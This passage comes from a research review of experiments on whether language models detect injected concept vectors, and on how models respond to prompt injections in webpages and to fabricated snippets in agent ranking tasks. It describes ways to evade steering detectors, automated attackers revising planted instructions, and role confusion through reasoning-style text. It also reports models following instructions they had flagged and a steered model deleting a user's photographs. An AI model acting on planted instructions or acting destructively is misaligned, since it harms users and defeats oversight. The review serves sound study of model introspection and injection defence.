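The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often on trials with one. Its main gate responds much less to injections than the post-trained model's does, and no single MLP meaningfully affects its answers. Macar and colleagues conclude that the circuit develops in post-training.

They used OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, to find out when in training this happens. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it often reported an injection when there was none (a false positive), and it reported one 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one. The detection rate first exceeded the false positive rate, by 9.8 points, after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two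 answers.

In Macar and colleagues' own training runs, DPO on mathematics alone produced a difference of 7.8 points. When they randomly swapped the better and worse answers, the difference almost disappeared. Preferences about mathematics can't have taught the model about injections, so detection seems to be a by-product. DPO may mainly give the model a reliable default "no" that an injection can weaken, but the researchers didn't identify the mechanism.

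Macar and colleagues removed the direction behind refusals from Gemma's activations to test whether a trained habit of denying internal states hides detection. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials on which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The main gate responded to injections as before, so it isn't specific to refusals. Four other models also improved, though by less, and removing a random direction generally didn't help.

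Gemma need not have become more sensitive to injections. In the Gaussian model from the theory section, if an injection shifts the internal signal by 1.81 standard deviations, a strict threshold for saying "yes" gives 10.8% detection with 0.1% false positives. A lower threshold gives 63.8% with 7.3%. Both pairs almost exactly match the measured rates. Gemma may therefore have registered the injections all along and become more likely to report them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that much of the signal for "yes" disappears in Qwen's last layers, which suggests something similar.

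Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector, which they added permanently to the MLP output at layer 29. They trained it on 400 concepts so that Gemma would name an injected concept and deny an injection when there was none. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, still without false positives. One constant vector can't add much new machinery, so this is good evidence that Gemma already had most of the machinery it needed for the task. The trained vector is itself a steering vector, but Gemma, as trained, denies any injection when no other vector is present.

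The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. With the trained vector, Gemma recognised prefilled answers as not its own only 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%. It also became less likely to report that a hint had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, with the rate on one benchmark falling from 44.6% to 19.4%. Macar and colleagues attribute this to shorter and more assertive answers, which probably resulted from training only on short, confident statements.

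### Locating an injection among ten words

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model a list of ten words, labelled "TOKEN 0" to "TOKEN 9", and tell it that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of them. The model must answer with the label of that word or "none", so the task requires neither a "yes" nor a grader. The text is identical with and without the injection. The researchers compare only the scores of the eleven allowed answers at the first output token, so the model can't learn anything from its own reply.

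The labels were digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled, and the table gives averages over these six versions of the task. Guessing at random among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

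All three models can locate injections, but Llama often reports one that isn't there. When the digits were shuffled, it named a position on 87% of the prompts with no injection.

The accuracy figures apply to concepts that Zou and colleagues selected because the models located them well. They searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 best concepts and tested 100 of these on new word lists. For a comparison group of low-accuracy concepts, with digits in order, Qwen named the correct position only 1.7% of the time, Llama 21.0% and Gemma 18.3%.

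The injections were also very strong and early. Zou and colleagues added a vector three to six times as long as the state at that word, after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen. This comes closer to replacing the word's state than to adjusting it, and almost all of the network's layers can then process the result.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads. The gate heads, 32 in each model's middle layers, influence whether the model names any position. The router heads, one or two in a later layer, influence which position it names. The researchers tested the gate heads by swapping the heads' outputs at the prompt's last token between runs with and without an injection.

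| Model | "None" in an injected run | Same, with normal gate outputs | A position named in an untouched run | Same, with injected gate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

The router heads get the location from the token just after the injected word. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that other word on 63% of trials and Llama on 70%. Gemma named the other word on 36% and the original word on 28%, so its answer must also depend on other components.

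In the most informative experiment, the researchers copied gate-head and router-head outputs from different runs into an untouched run. For example, the gate outputs might come from a run with an injection at word 2 and the router outputs from one with an injection at word 7. Across all such pairs, the models named the injection position from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run on only 3% to 5%. On most of the remaining trials, they answered "none" or named one of the eight other positions.

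When the gate heads had their normal outputs, injected router outputs did not fully restore the reports, and the models still answered "none" on 54% to 76% of trials. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect support for Lindsey's fourth criterion, because the model doesn't translate the vector directly into a label. However, a question such as "Which of these words is a fruit, if any?" also requires deciding whether to name a position and which one. The same heads might do this without representing anything about the model's own state, and Zou and colleagues don't report testing them on such a question.

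They did examine why the models locate some concepts better than others. An injection changes a gate head's attention score for a position by

Δs = (Δk·q′ + k·Δq) / √d

where k is the key at that position without the injection, Δk is the change in the key, q′ is the last token's query with the injection, Δq is the change in the query, and d is the dimension of the head. The first term had the larger effect on the models' answers. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the others, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. Success therefore depends more on whether the gate heads can read the change than on its size. A detector built for certain directions would behave this way.

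Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered for detection, and removing whole attention layers had little effect. Their result may differ from Zou and colleagues' because of the task. Zou and colleagues inject the vector at one earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to the answer. Zou and colleagues didn't study the MLPs, so it is unclear whether their models also have gate features like Gemma 27B's.

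### A written word and a random direction

Zou and colleagues ran two controls to find out what the models respond to. In the first, they replaced one of the ten words in the list with the concept word and injected nothing. In the second, they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. The table shows how often the models named the affected position with digits in order.

| Model | Concept vector | Concept word in the text | Random direction |
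|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

In Hahami and colleagues' experiment, Llama might have located the altered sentence just as it would a sentence with an odd word, such as "garlic" in a list of verbs. The first control addresses this possibility. The models in Zou and colleagues' experiment rarely named the position of the written concept, and a random word had about the same effect, so the written concept alone doesn't produce the reports.

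The models report a vector but not the corresponding word, which does not establish source attribution because the two differ in more than their source. An ordinary word leaves the model's state at its usual length, while the vector is several times longer than the state it is added to. A detector for unusually strong activity in certain directions would respond to the vector and not the word, without any information about where the activity came from. The question in the prompt also covers only external changes, so a model that did notice the odd word would still be right to answer "none". The control therefore rules out the word itself as the explanation, but other text with a stronger effect on the model's state might still be mistaken for an injection.

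The second control, which injected random directions, rules out size as the sole cause. The models named a position, right or wrong, about as rarely as they did on untouched prompts, or even less often. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what was injected and that the models have no general anomaly detector.

The first conclusion is well supported, though the comparison favours the concept vectors because the researchers selected the concepts and tuned the layer and strength for success. In Llama and Gemma, even low-accuracy concepts did clearly better than random directions. In Qwen, the difference was small (1.7% compared with 0.8%).

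The second conclusion is too strong if many specific detectors feed a general one, as the carriers feed the gates in Gemma 27B. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any meaningful direction, so the specific detectors would mostly not respond to it. A response to meaningful directions also doesn't imply that the model identifies their meaning, since the task doesn't require it to name the concept.

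### Whether the circuits separate text from injection

Both papers show that an internal change can alter a model's report while the text stays the same, and both identify components that produce this effect. This is strong evidence against the claim that an injection is necessarily invisible to the model. It doesn't settle source attribution, because neither paper measures those components while the model reads a manipulative prompt. Macar and colleagues gave Gemma 500 jailbreak prompts, with and without their trained vector, but scored only the replies. Zou and colleagues tested written words but didn't intervene on the gate or router heads.

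Text may affect the same circuit. The gaslight text that Singh and colleagues used often made Gemma 3 27B claim an injection, so it must somehow have overcome the default "no". An experimenter could measure the main gate while Gemma reads this text. If the gate's activity fell as it does after an injection, it would not show whether text or an injection was the source. If it stayed high while Gemma still answered "yes", text and injection would act through different routes, and the gate could help tell them apart. In their three-way test, Singh and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, not at the circuits.

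*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gemma 3 27B often mistakes an injected concept for something in an image. The researchers told the model that an injected thought was separate from the image, and asked it what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was. With a plain gray image and a concept vector added at layer 37, one fifth as long as the model's own state, Gemma correctly reported the concept as a thought and not as something it saw on 34.7% of trials. On 22.7%, it said that it saw the concept in the image, and this rose to 51% when the vector was twice as strong. Gemma almost never reported an injection when there was none, and random directions had no effect.

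When the image showed an unrelated object, correct reports of the thought fell to 2.7%, partly because Gemma detected 15.3% of injections, compared with 44.7% with the gray image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues didn't examine the gates, but they used the same model and injection layer as Macar and colleagues. Gemma can evidently detect and name an injected concept but still wrongly attribute it to its input.

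It is also unclear whether models use these circuits for their ordinary states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal values, such as the activity of a single neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the natural values well but often didn't change to match when the researchers overwrote a value, so the models were relying on other signals that correlated with it. Training on overwritten values fixed much of this. After that training, the heads that carried natural values only partly overlapped with those that carried overwritten values. If larger models also use partly separate routes without such training, later layers could in principle compare the routes to distinguish an injected concept from one that arose from the text.

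## Training models to notice injections, and whether noticing helps them resist

Models that haven't been trained to detect injections often miss them or misname the concept. Either the vector leaves no usable trace, or the models have never learned to report the trace it leaves. Finetuning can help tell these apart, because a model can't learn to report something that never reaches its later layers. It also lets researchers test resistance directly, by steering the same model before and after it learns to detect steering.

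### Teaching a model to detect steering

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) began with DeepSeek 7B and 40 concepts. Before training, the model detected 3 of 240 injections and typically replied that an AI language model can't detect thoughts. He added each concept's vector at the last token of the prompt and finetuned the model to name the concept, or to deny an injection when there was none. On 20 new concepts, the model then detected 95% of the injections at every strength he tried and gave no false positives in 60 trials. It named the right concept 85% of the time at the lowest strength but 55% at the highest, partly because strong vectors made it repeat "I detect" over and over.

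In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa extended the method to seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 500 training concepts, ranging from "hammer" and "courage" to Japanese and German words. They left the original weights frozen and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on four kinds of material:

- 3,000 examples with a concept vector at one of six strengths, where the correct answer reports the injection and names the concept.
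- 3,000 control examples, which included untouched prompts, random vectors, and prompts that announced one concept while the researchers injected another. If the prompt mentions joy and the vector is for fear, the model should answer "fear, not joy".
- 828 multiple-choice examples. Some of the options were close relatives, such as Mount Everest, a mountain and Mount Fuji, so a vague sense of the topic wasn't enough.
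- 6,828 ordinary instructions with no injection, meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including abstract nouns, verbs, kinds of text such as SQL queries, and words in 13 languages. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5% of the injections and correctly identifying 71.2%. It had no false positives on 125 clean inputs, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 3%. Llama 3 8B detected only 43%, and the researchers don't fully understand why the models differ so much.

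Training one model took about four hours on a single graphics processor. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that models could easily acquire the ability to notice injections, and that evaluations based on steering may be reliable only for a limited time.

The models could detect vectors in some places where training had never put them, so they had not simply learned to check one place. Training always added the vector at the last token, about two thirds of the way through the network. Gemma 2 9B detected 84% of injections at the last token, 88% at the first and 93% at a middle one. It also detected 88% of the vectors added halfway through the network, but only 12% of those added a quarter of the way through.

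### What the trained detector responds to

Detection had a fairly sharp threshold in injection strength. It rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa had expected from the signal-to-noise formula.

Direction matters at least as much. The researchers made vectors for the same concepts in ten ways and scaled them all to the same length. Some methods subtract averages, as in training, and others train a classifier to separate a concept's activations from the rest. Several of these produced vectors close to the training ones, and the models detected them. Other methods, such as principal component analysis, find the directions along which a concept's activations vary. These vectors were almost perpendicular to the training ones, and the models almost never detected them. Across methods, the correlation between similarity to the training vectors and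 the detection rate was above 0.9.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that somebody could use such vectors to evade a model trained to detect steering. This would only work if the vectors still steered the model as intended, which is doubtful for some of them. For example, the researchers measured how activations for bread vary using 17 prompts, from "Define bread" to "Write a short story involving bread". The main variation among these may have more to do with the kind of request than with bread. Failing to detect a vector matters little if the vector has no effect on bread-related behaviour.

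The detector doesn't report random vectors partly because the control examples trained the models to answer "no" to them. Such training can't explain why the untrained models that Zou and colleagues tested also didn't respond to random directions. Training may therefore have increased a selectivity that already existed, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

Competing text in the prompt can cause the trained models to miss an injection. In one test, Fonseca Rivera and Africa filled the prompt with remarks about how wonderful cats are and injected the vector for "dog". Correct identification fell to 70% with competing text of this kind. The errors were missed detections, in which the model reported nothing unusual rather than naming the concept in the text.

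This is mildly encouraging for source attribution, since the models did not mistake the cats in the text for an injected thought. The misses may occur because text about cats makes other animals more expected, so the dog vector stands out less. But all of these trials included a vector. A harder test would use the "gaslight" text from *Can LLMs Introspect?* and inject nothing. The clean inputs contained no such text, so the absence of false positives on them doesn't show that the models can tell an insistent prompt from a vector.

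### How different vectors lead to the same answer

Fonseca Rivera and Africa followed injected vectors through Gemma 2 9B to see what training had changed. At each layer after the injection, they subtracted the model's state without the injection from its state with it. At the injection layer, the difference is the vector itself, so it points in a different direction for "anger" than for "love". Over the next 13 layers, the differences for 18 new concepts turned steadily towards one shared direction, which the researchers call the detection direction.

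A simple formula predicts much of this change:

Δ = Av + b

Here v is the injected vector, Δ is the difference it makes at the last layer, A is a matrix that can rotate and stretch v, and b is a fixed shift. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted A and b to 140 training concepts. For new concepts, the predicted and actual differences had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they allowed only stretching, the similarity was 0.44, so most of the effect does seem to be a rotation.

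The rotation makes the vector push the model toward answering "Yes". The researchers compared the vector for "anger" with the directions that the model uses to score each possible next word. Before the rotation, the vector had almost no effect on the score for "Yes" (−1.7) or "No" (0.0). Afterwards, it raised "Yes" by 95.8 and lowered "No" by 155.9, but the concept of anger itself became weaker. The model must therefore get the name of the concept at least partly from something other than the rotated vector, perhaps from the keys and values stored at the steered position.

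A formula of this kind can also predict how the untrained model rotates injected vectors, but that model rotates them towards a different direction. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa put the change predicted for the untrained model into the trained one, the trained model did not report an injection. They conclude that finetuning redirected an existing pathway instead of building a new one. The pathway doesn't depend on a few attention heads. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%, and detection disappeared only when the researchers held attention at its normal values in all 13 later layers.

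Macar and colleagues show in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that several separate directions can each trigger a report in Gemma 3 27B without such training, too.

Training models to detect steering lowered their scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge across 57 subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest this happened because the adapter has to change the layers after the injection, which the model also needs for other tasks.

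### Detecting a vector without resisting it

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether a model that notices a push towards a wrong answer discounts it. They used 150 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, made a vector for the wrong answer, and injected it at a range of strengths. They counted how often the model gave that wrong answer, with and without the detection adapter.

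The models trained to detect steering gave the targeted wrong answer more often than the untrained ones, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points depending on the model. The training therefore made them easier to steer, at least by this measure.

Part of the gap may come from how the test counts answers. At high injection strengths, untrained models tend to produce incoherent output, which can't count as the targeted wrong answer. In the invented example below, the trained model looks 15 points easier to steer, although it also gives the right answer more often.

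| Invented numbers | Targeted wrong answer | Right answer | Incoherent or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Trained model | 45% | 35% | 20% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa chose this measure because they wanted one that doesn't depend on coherence, but a model whose output becomes incoherent scores as if it had resisted. The share of right answers is at least as informative about resistance. If incoherence fully explained the gap between the models, the gap should mostly disappear at injection strengths where both still write normally.

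Fonseca Rivera and Africa favour another explanation, that finetuning damaged the model. If the adapter has weakened the model's memory of a fact, a vector for the wrong answer can more easily change its response. The lower MMLU scores fit this explanation, as does a separate test in which a trained model agreed to harmful requests more often than the original, even without steering. Finetuning a model for just as long on ordinary instructions alone would help test it. If that model became equally easy to steer, learning to detect injections would not be the cause.

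The training objective could also have contributed more directly. It rewards the model for naming the injected concept, which requires carrying that concept through to its answer. When the concept is a wrong answer, the same habit might make the model more likely to give that answer. This is speculative, but training a model to report injections without naming the concepts could test it.

The models also learned to report a vector when asked about one, but the ordinary instructions in their training never came with an injection, so they had no practice using what they detect while doing something else. The PopQA results show that detection doesn't automatically lead to resistance, but they leave open whether a model that has just reported "an injected thought about Rome" would still name Rome as the capital of France. An experimenter could test this by asking about the injection first and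 then asking the factual question with the vector still active.

Resisting an injection is probably harder than reporting it. A model can report an injection if it has one signal that favours "yes" and some information about the concept, but to resist it, the model has to cancel the vector's effect on the answer. Later layers have already begun to process the vector by the time anything detects it.

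McKenzie and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of training. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that begin off topic, admit the mistake and then return to the question. They trained the model only on the correction, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. When they steered it towards unrelated subjects, it interrupted itself to start again more often than it had before finetuning, but the share of these attempts that improved the answer stayed the same.

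Neither group trained a model to answer correctly while a vector pushed it towards wrong answers. McKenzie and colleagues say the next step is training under active steering, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa think resistance probably needs its own objective. They leave open whether a model could learn resistance without becoming worse at detection. So the evidence that detection and resistance are separate is fairly good, but the extra susceptibility on PopQA may have little to do with noticing itself.

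### Training a model to find the altered sentence

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained models on a task whose answer isn't "yes" or "no". They first repeated the check from their group's earlier paper, *Detecting the Disturbance*, on Llama 3.1 8B. As in that paper, an injection moved the model's answer towards "yes" just as far on questions whose answer is plainly "no" as on the question about an injected thought.

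The paper's appendix reports almost the same numbers but gives the opposite conclusion, that the model's reports are genuine. It describes −0.006 as the average shift on the plain questions, while the main text describes it as the average difference between the two kinds of question. The main text's reading is more credible because it matches the plotted results and the earlier paper.

The researchers trained the model on the earlier paper's task of finding the one altered sentence among ten. They wrote the start of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", and trained the model to supply the number. The concept, strength and layer varied between examples. They then tested the model on new concepts and on a task it had not been trained on, comparing the strengths of two injections. The table gives the average accuracy over all the layers and strengths they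 tested.

| Model | Location before training (chance 10%) | Location after | Strength comparison before (chance 50%) | Strength comparison after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

The smallest model improved most at finding the sentence. The two larger models could already do this perfectly at their best setting before training, so their averages rose because more settings worked. They may also have gained less because training injected vectors no later than layer 15. These layers make up all of the 1B model but only half of the 8B model, and the test also included later layers.

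Varying the injection layer during training was important. When Hahami and colleagues always injected at layer 3, the 1B model reached only 28.2%. When they trained it on random vectors instead of concept vectors, it reached 14.9%, so practice with arbitrary disturbances did little to help it find meaningful ones. The training used in the table slightly reduced other abilities, with the MMLU score falling from 49.1% to 46.7% in the 1B model and from 69.6% to 67.7% in the 8B model.

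The skill carried over to new concepts, but the evidence that it carried over to comparing strengths is weaker than it sounds. The researchers emphasise that the 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% when training also taught it to name the concept. Guessing would give 50%, so the model went from doing worse than guessing to doing about as well. At its best setting, it rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is hard to attribute to luck, so it can apparently compare strengths under some conditions. Its accuracy at the other settings must have averaged roughly chance.

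As in the earlier paper, every example contained an injection, so the task can't show that the model can tell whether one is present. The model may have learned only to name whichever sentence stands out.

### What a trained report says about the untrained model

Singh and colleagues leave finetuned models out of their tests because finetuning may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. The results above support this concern. The detectors in *Steering Awareness* respond to vectors like those they were trained on, and the ability to find a sentence carries over only partly to comparing two.

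Training can also change the internal states the model is meant to report. In one experiment on reporting a neuron's activity, Tang and colleagues switched the adapter off while the model read the text and on for the question, so the reported states were the original model's. The reports still matched natural values well, but they were no better than chance when the researchers overwrote a value. With the adapter on throughout, the models could report some overwritten values from early layers. Success after finetuning may therefore depend on whether training made the state easier to read.

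Finding out what was available before training requires examining the original network. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) worked with Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. While they carried out a neutral task, he injected either a direction that other researchers had linked to descriptions of pain or directions for sadness and fear. He then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. In a control condition, the model saw the same altered answer without any injection, which showed how much it could infer from its own words.

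The untrained models reported almost nothing beyond what could be learned from the text. Qwen 2.5 32B did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. But a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy just before the report began. Ferrara had not steered the tokens of the question, so the models' attention must have carried the information there.

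He then trained an adapter to report the state, using answers whose text was identical with and without the injection. On 40 new tasks, the 7B and 8B models reported the correct state every time. This is the clearest case of a model learning to report a state it already had but didn't report before. However, when he trained an adapter on some states and tested it on others, it often answered that nothing had changed or named a similar state from its training.

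Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the signal for "yes" fade in Qwen's last layers, and a single constant vector improved detection in Gemma. Both results also suggest that the missing step is reporting the injection. A low detection rate in a model that hasn't been trained to notice injections is therefore poor evidence that the injection left no readable trace.

A trained model's success also doesn't show that the untrained model was using the information to monitor itself. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, and an adapter can learn to use it for the first time. In Ferrara's experiments, the injected state did affect a model's behavior, even though the model didn't report it. When Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with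 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

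## What models notice and resist when nobody asks them

Most detection experiments tell the model that somebody may have tampered with its activations and then ask whether it noticed. In ordinary use, a model gets a task and no warning, so it has to report any problem unprompted or adjust for it while working. If the proposed distinction between prompting and steering is right, models should be able to do this with manipulative text but not with an injected vector. In practice, models often act on manipulative text without identifying it as manipulation, and one model sometimes recovers from steering halfway through an answer.

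### Misleading text in a ranking task

Some people now let AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search, choose products or jobs for them. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) tested whether fabricated text could change such choices. They had eight commercial models rank seven listings for, say, supplements or rental homes. One listing truthfully stated that it was free of something the researchers had invented, such as a made-up ingredient. The context also contained a snippet, written like a research abstract, that linked the invented ingredient to serious harm. If taken as true, the snippet was a reason to rank that listing higher.

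The snippet came before the listings, after them in the same user message, or after them as a search result. The researchers also asked the models to explain their rankings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether each explanation identified the invented ingredient or the snippet as an attempt at manipulation. It read 50 explanations for each combination of model, placement and one of the four kinds of listing.

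| Placement of the snippet | Claude Opus 4.8, average | Claude Opus 4.8, range across kinds of listing | Highest rate for another model with one kind of listing | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listings | 0.5% | 0–2% | 16% | 1.1% |
| After the listings, same message | 22% | 10–32% | 6% | 3.4% |
| After the listings, as a search result | 7.5% | 6–10% | 8% | 2.1% |

When the snippet followed the listings in the user's message, Opus 4.8 wrote 44 of the 55 explanations that mentioned manipulation. GPT 5.4 mentioned it once in 600 explanations, and its smaller version never did. In the search condition, most models' explanations treated the invented ingredient as real and usually cited it in the listing's favour. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, found even fewer mentions of manipulation than Haiku did, so the low rates don't come from Haiku being too strict.

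Davidson and colleagues suggest that a snippet looks more out of place after the listings. Opus 4.8 also objected less often when the same text, in the same position, was labeled as a search result. One possible reason is that a search for an unfamiliar ingredient ought to return something like a research abstract, whereas a user has little reason to paste one below a list of supplements.

The models mentioned manipulation least often where the snippet influenced them most. With the snippet in front, the listing ranked in the top two 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of listing. With the snippet as a search result, the listing ranked there 35% to 56% of the time, compared with 29% for a random ranking. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference to how much the search results influenced them.

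When the researchers asked directly whether the snippet was genuine, seven of the eight models called it fake in 98% to 100% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 80%. So the models could apparently recognise the fabrication but seldom mentioned it while ranking. However, every snippet in the test was fabricated, so the test couldn't measure how often the models would call a genuine snippet fake. In a separate test, the models scored the credibility of real and invented concepts. When the real concept had become public only after their training, they gave it the higher score in just 56% to 71% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The near-perfect result may therefore be partly due to the models readily calling anything unfamiliar fake.

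The explanations are also an imperfect record of what the models noticed. The models wrote them on request, and these explanations aren't the hidden reasoning that commercial models produce before answering. When an explanation cited the invented ingredient, the listing's actual change in rank contradicted the explanation about 30% of the time.

Models that mentioned manipulation more often weren't necessarily better at resisting it. Opus 4.8 mentioned it most often but was among the models that the search result influenced most. In one example, it called the snippet fabricated and still promoted the listing. GPT 5.4 almost never mentioned manipulation, but the search result didn't make it favour the listing and sometimes led it to rank the listing lower. Fonseca Rivera and Africa likewise found that training models to detect vectors didn't help the models resist them.

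### Instructions hidden in webpages

The snippet gives the model false information but no instructions. In a prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in material that the model processes for a user, such as a webpage. Despite its name, this method uses only text and doesn't edit the activations. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 webpages with planted instructions, most of them from real websites, and made a clean copy of each page for comparison.

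Fifteen models processed the test pages in two runs. In one, they only had to say whether a page contained a planted instruction. In the other, they carried out a user's task on the page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether they had followed the planted instruction. In 74.15% of cases where a model followed the instruction, it had flagged the page in the other run.

When asked, the models flagged 74.15% of the pages that had misled them, which is close to their rate for all pages with a planted instruction. The accuracy and false positive rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that this overall rate averaged about 79% across the fifteen models. The comparison is rough, because the 74.15% gives more weight to models that often follow planted instructions. Still, it suggests that a model's ability to flag a page on request is a poor predictor of whether it will obey the page while working.

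By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of the pages with planted instructions and GPT-5.5 about 97%. But Sonnet 5 flagged the instruction and still followed it on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. Both models also flagged about 21% of the clean pages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 69% of them, so some of the flags reflect a general tendency to suspect webpages.

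The results also depend on what counts as following an instruction. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put agents in a test environment and checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The original instructions succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of tasks, so many of the cases that GPT-5.4 counted as following may have been partial, although the tasks and set-ups also differed. When an automated attacker could revise the instruction up to 64 times, it succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and on 65.23% against GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 had resisted fixed instructions better.

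Because the two runs were separate, they don't show what a model registered while it was working. It may have had the same information both times and used it only when asked, or the question may have prompted a check it wouldn't otherwise have made. Either way, the gap resembles the one Ferrara found with vectors, where a classifier could read the injected state from a model that didn't report it. An experimenter could narrow the explanation by asking about planted instructions immediately after the task, or by looking for a sign of detection in the model's activations during it.

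### How models judge who is speaking

To discount an instruction on a webpage, a model has to keep track of where the instruction came from. The software puts tags in the context to mark each part's role, such as the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and later tokens can attend to these tags. However, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models also infer the speaker from the style of the text, and that style can outweigh the tags.

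They trained linear probes to identify from a model's activations which role's tags surrounded a passage. The training texts were ordinary web pages, and each appeared once in every role's tags, so content and style were the same across roles and the probes could learn only the difference the tags made.

The researchers then applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a conversation about gardening. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to "this is the model's own reasoning" for passages that really were the model's reasoning.

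| Tags around the conversation | Probability of "own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as the user's message | 85% |

In the last condition, the probe gave the correct role, "user", a probability of only 2%. The writing style alone was enough to make the model represent these passages the way it represents its own reasoning.

Style also affects what models do. Ye and colleagues gave six models harmful requests along with text that resembled the models' own reasoning. When they rephrased this text to remove the style but keep the argument, compliance fell from 61% to 10%. In agent tasks with planted instructions, the probe's reading predicted whether the instructions would succeed before the model had written anything. Across 1,000 attempts, they succeeded 2% of the time when the probe's reading showed the least confusion about roles and 70%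 when it showed the most.

These results show that style influences both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour, but not that it influences behaviour through the representation that the probe reads. The probe also doesn't show how the model would answer if asked who wrote a passage. Tags also affect behaviour, since most models in the ranking task gave the snippet less weight as a search result than as part of the user's message. A research abstract is the sort of text a search returns, so style and tags matched in that experiment.

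Claude made a similar mistake in Lindsey's prefill experiment, when it accepted somebody else's word as its own because the word matched an injected vector. In the gardening conversation, the model's state classifies a passage as the model's own reasoning because the passage sounds like it. Both judgements rely on resemblance, and a person who can create that resemblance can mislead the model through text as well as through activations.

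A model can read every word of a text, and quote it if asked, without recognising that somebody wrote it to manipulate the model. To recognise this, the model must also connect the text with its source and with a reason to distrust that source.

### A question without an explanation

The closest thing to an unprompted report of steering comes from a side experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey left out the explanation of thought injection and asked Claude Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" He injected concept vectors at the layer that had worked best before, at strength 2. The share of affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspective awareness.

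The increase is probably real. If both rates come from 50 trials, it would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, though its true size could be between about 4 and 40 percentage points. But we would also expect a rise from 20% to 42% if the vector merely made the model less certain of its answer. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, injections make answers less decisive, which would move a fairly firm "no" towards an even split, roughly as happened here. A better control than the plain questions Lindsey used would be a question unrelated to the model's state that Opus 4.1 also answers with "yes" about 20% of the time.

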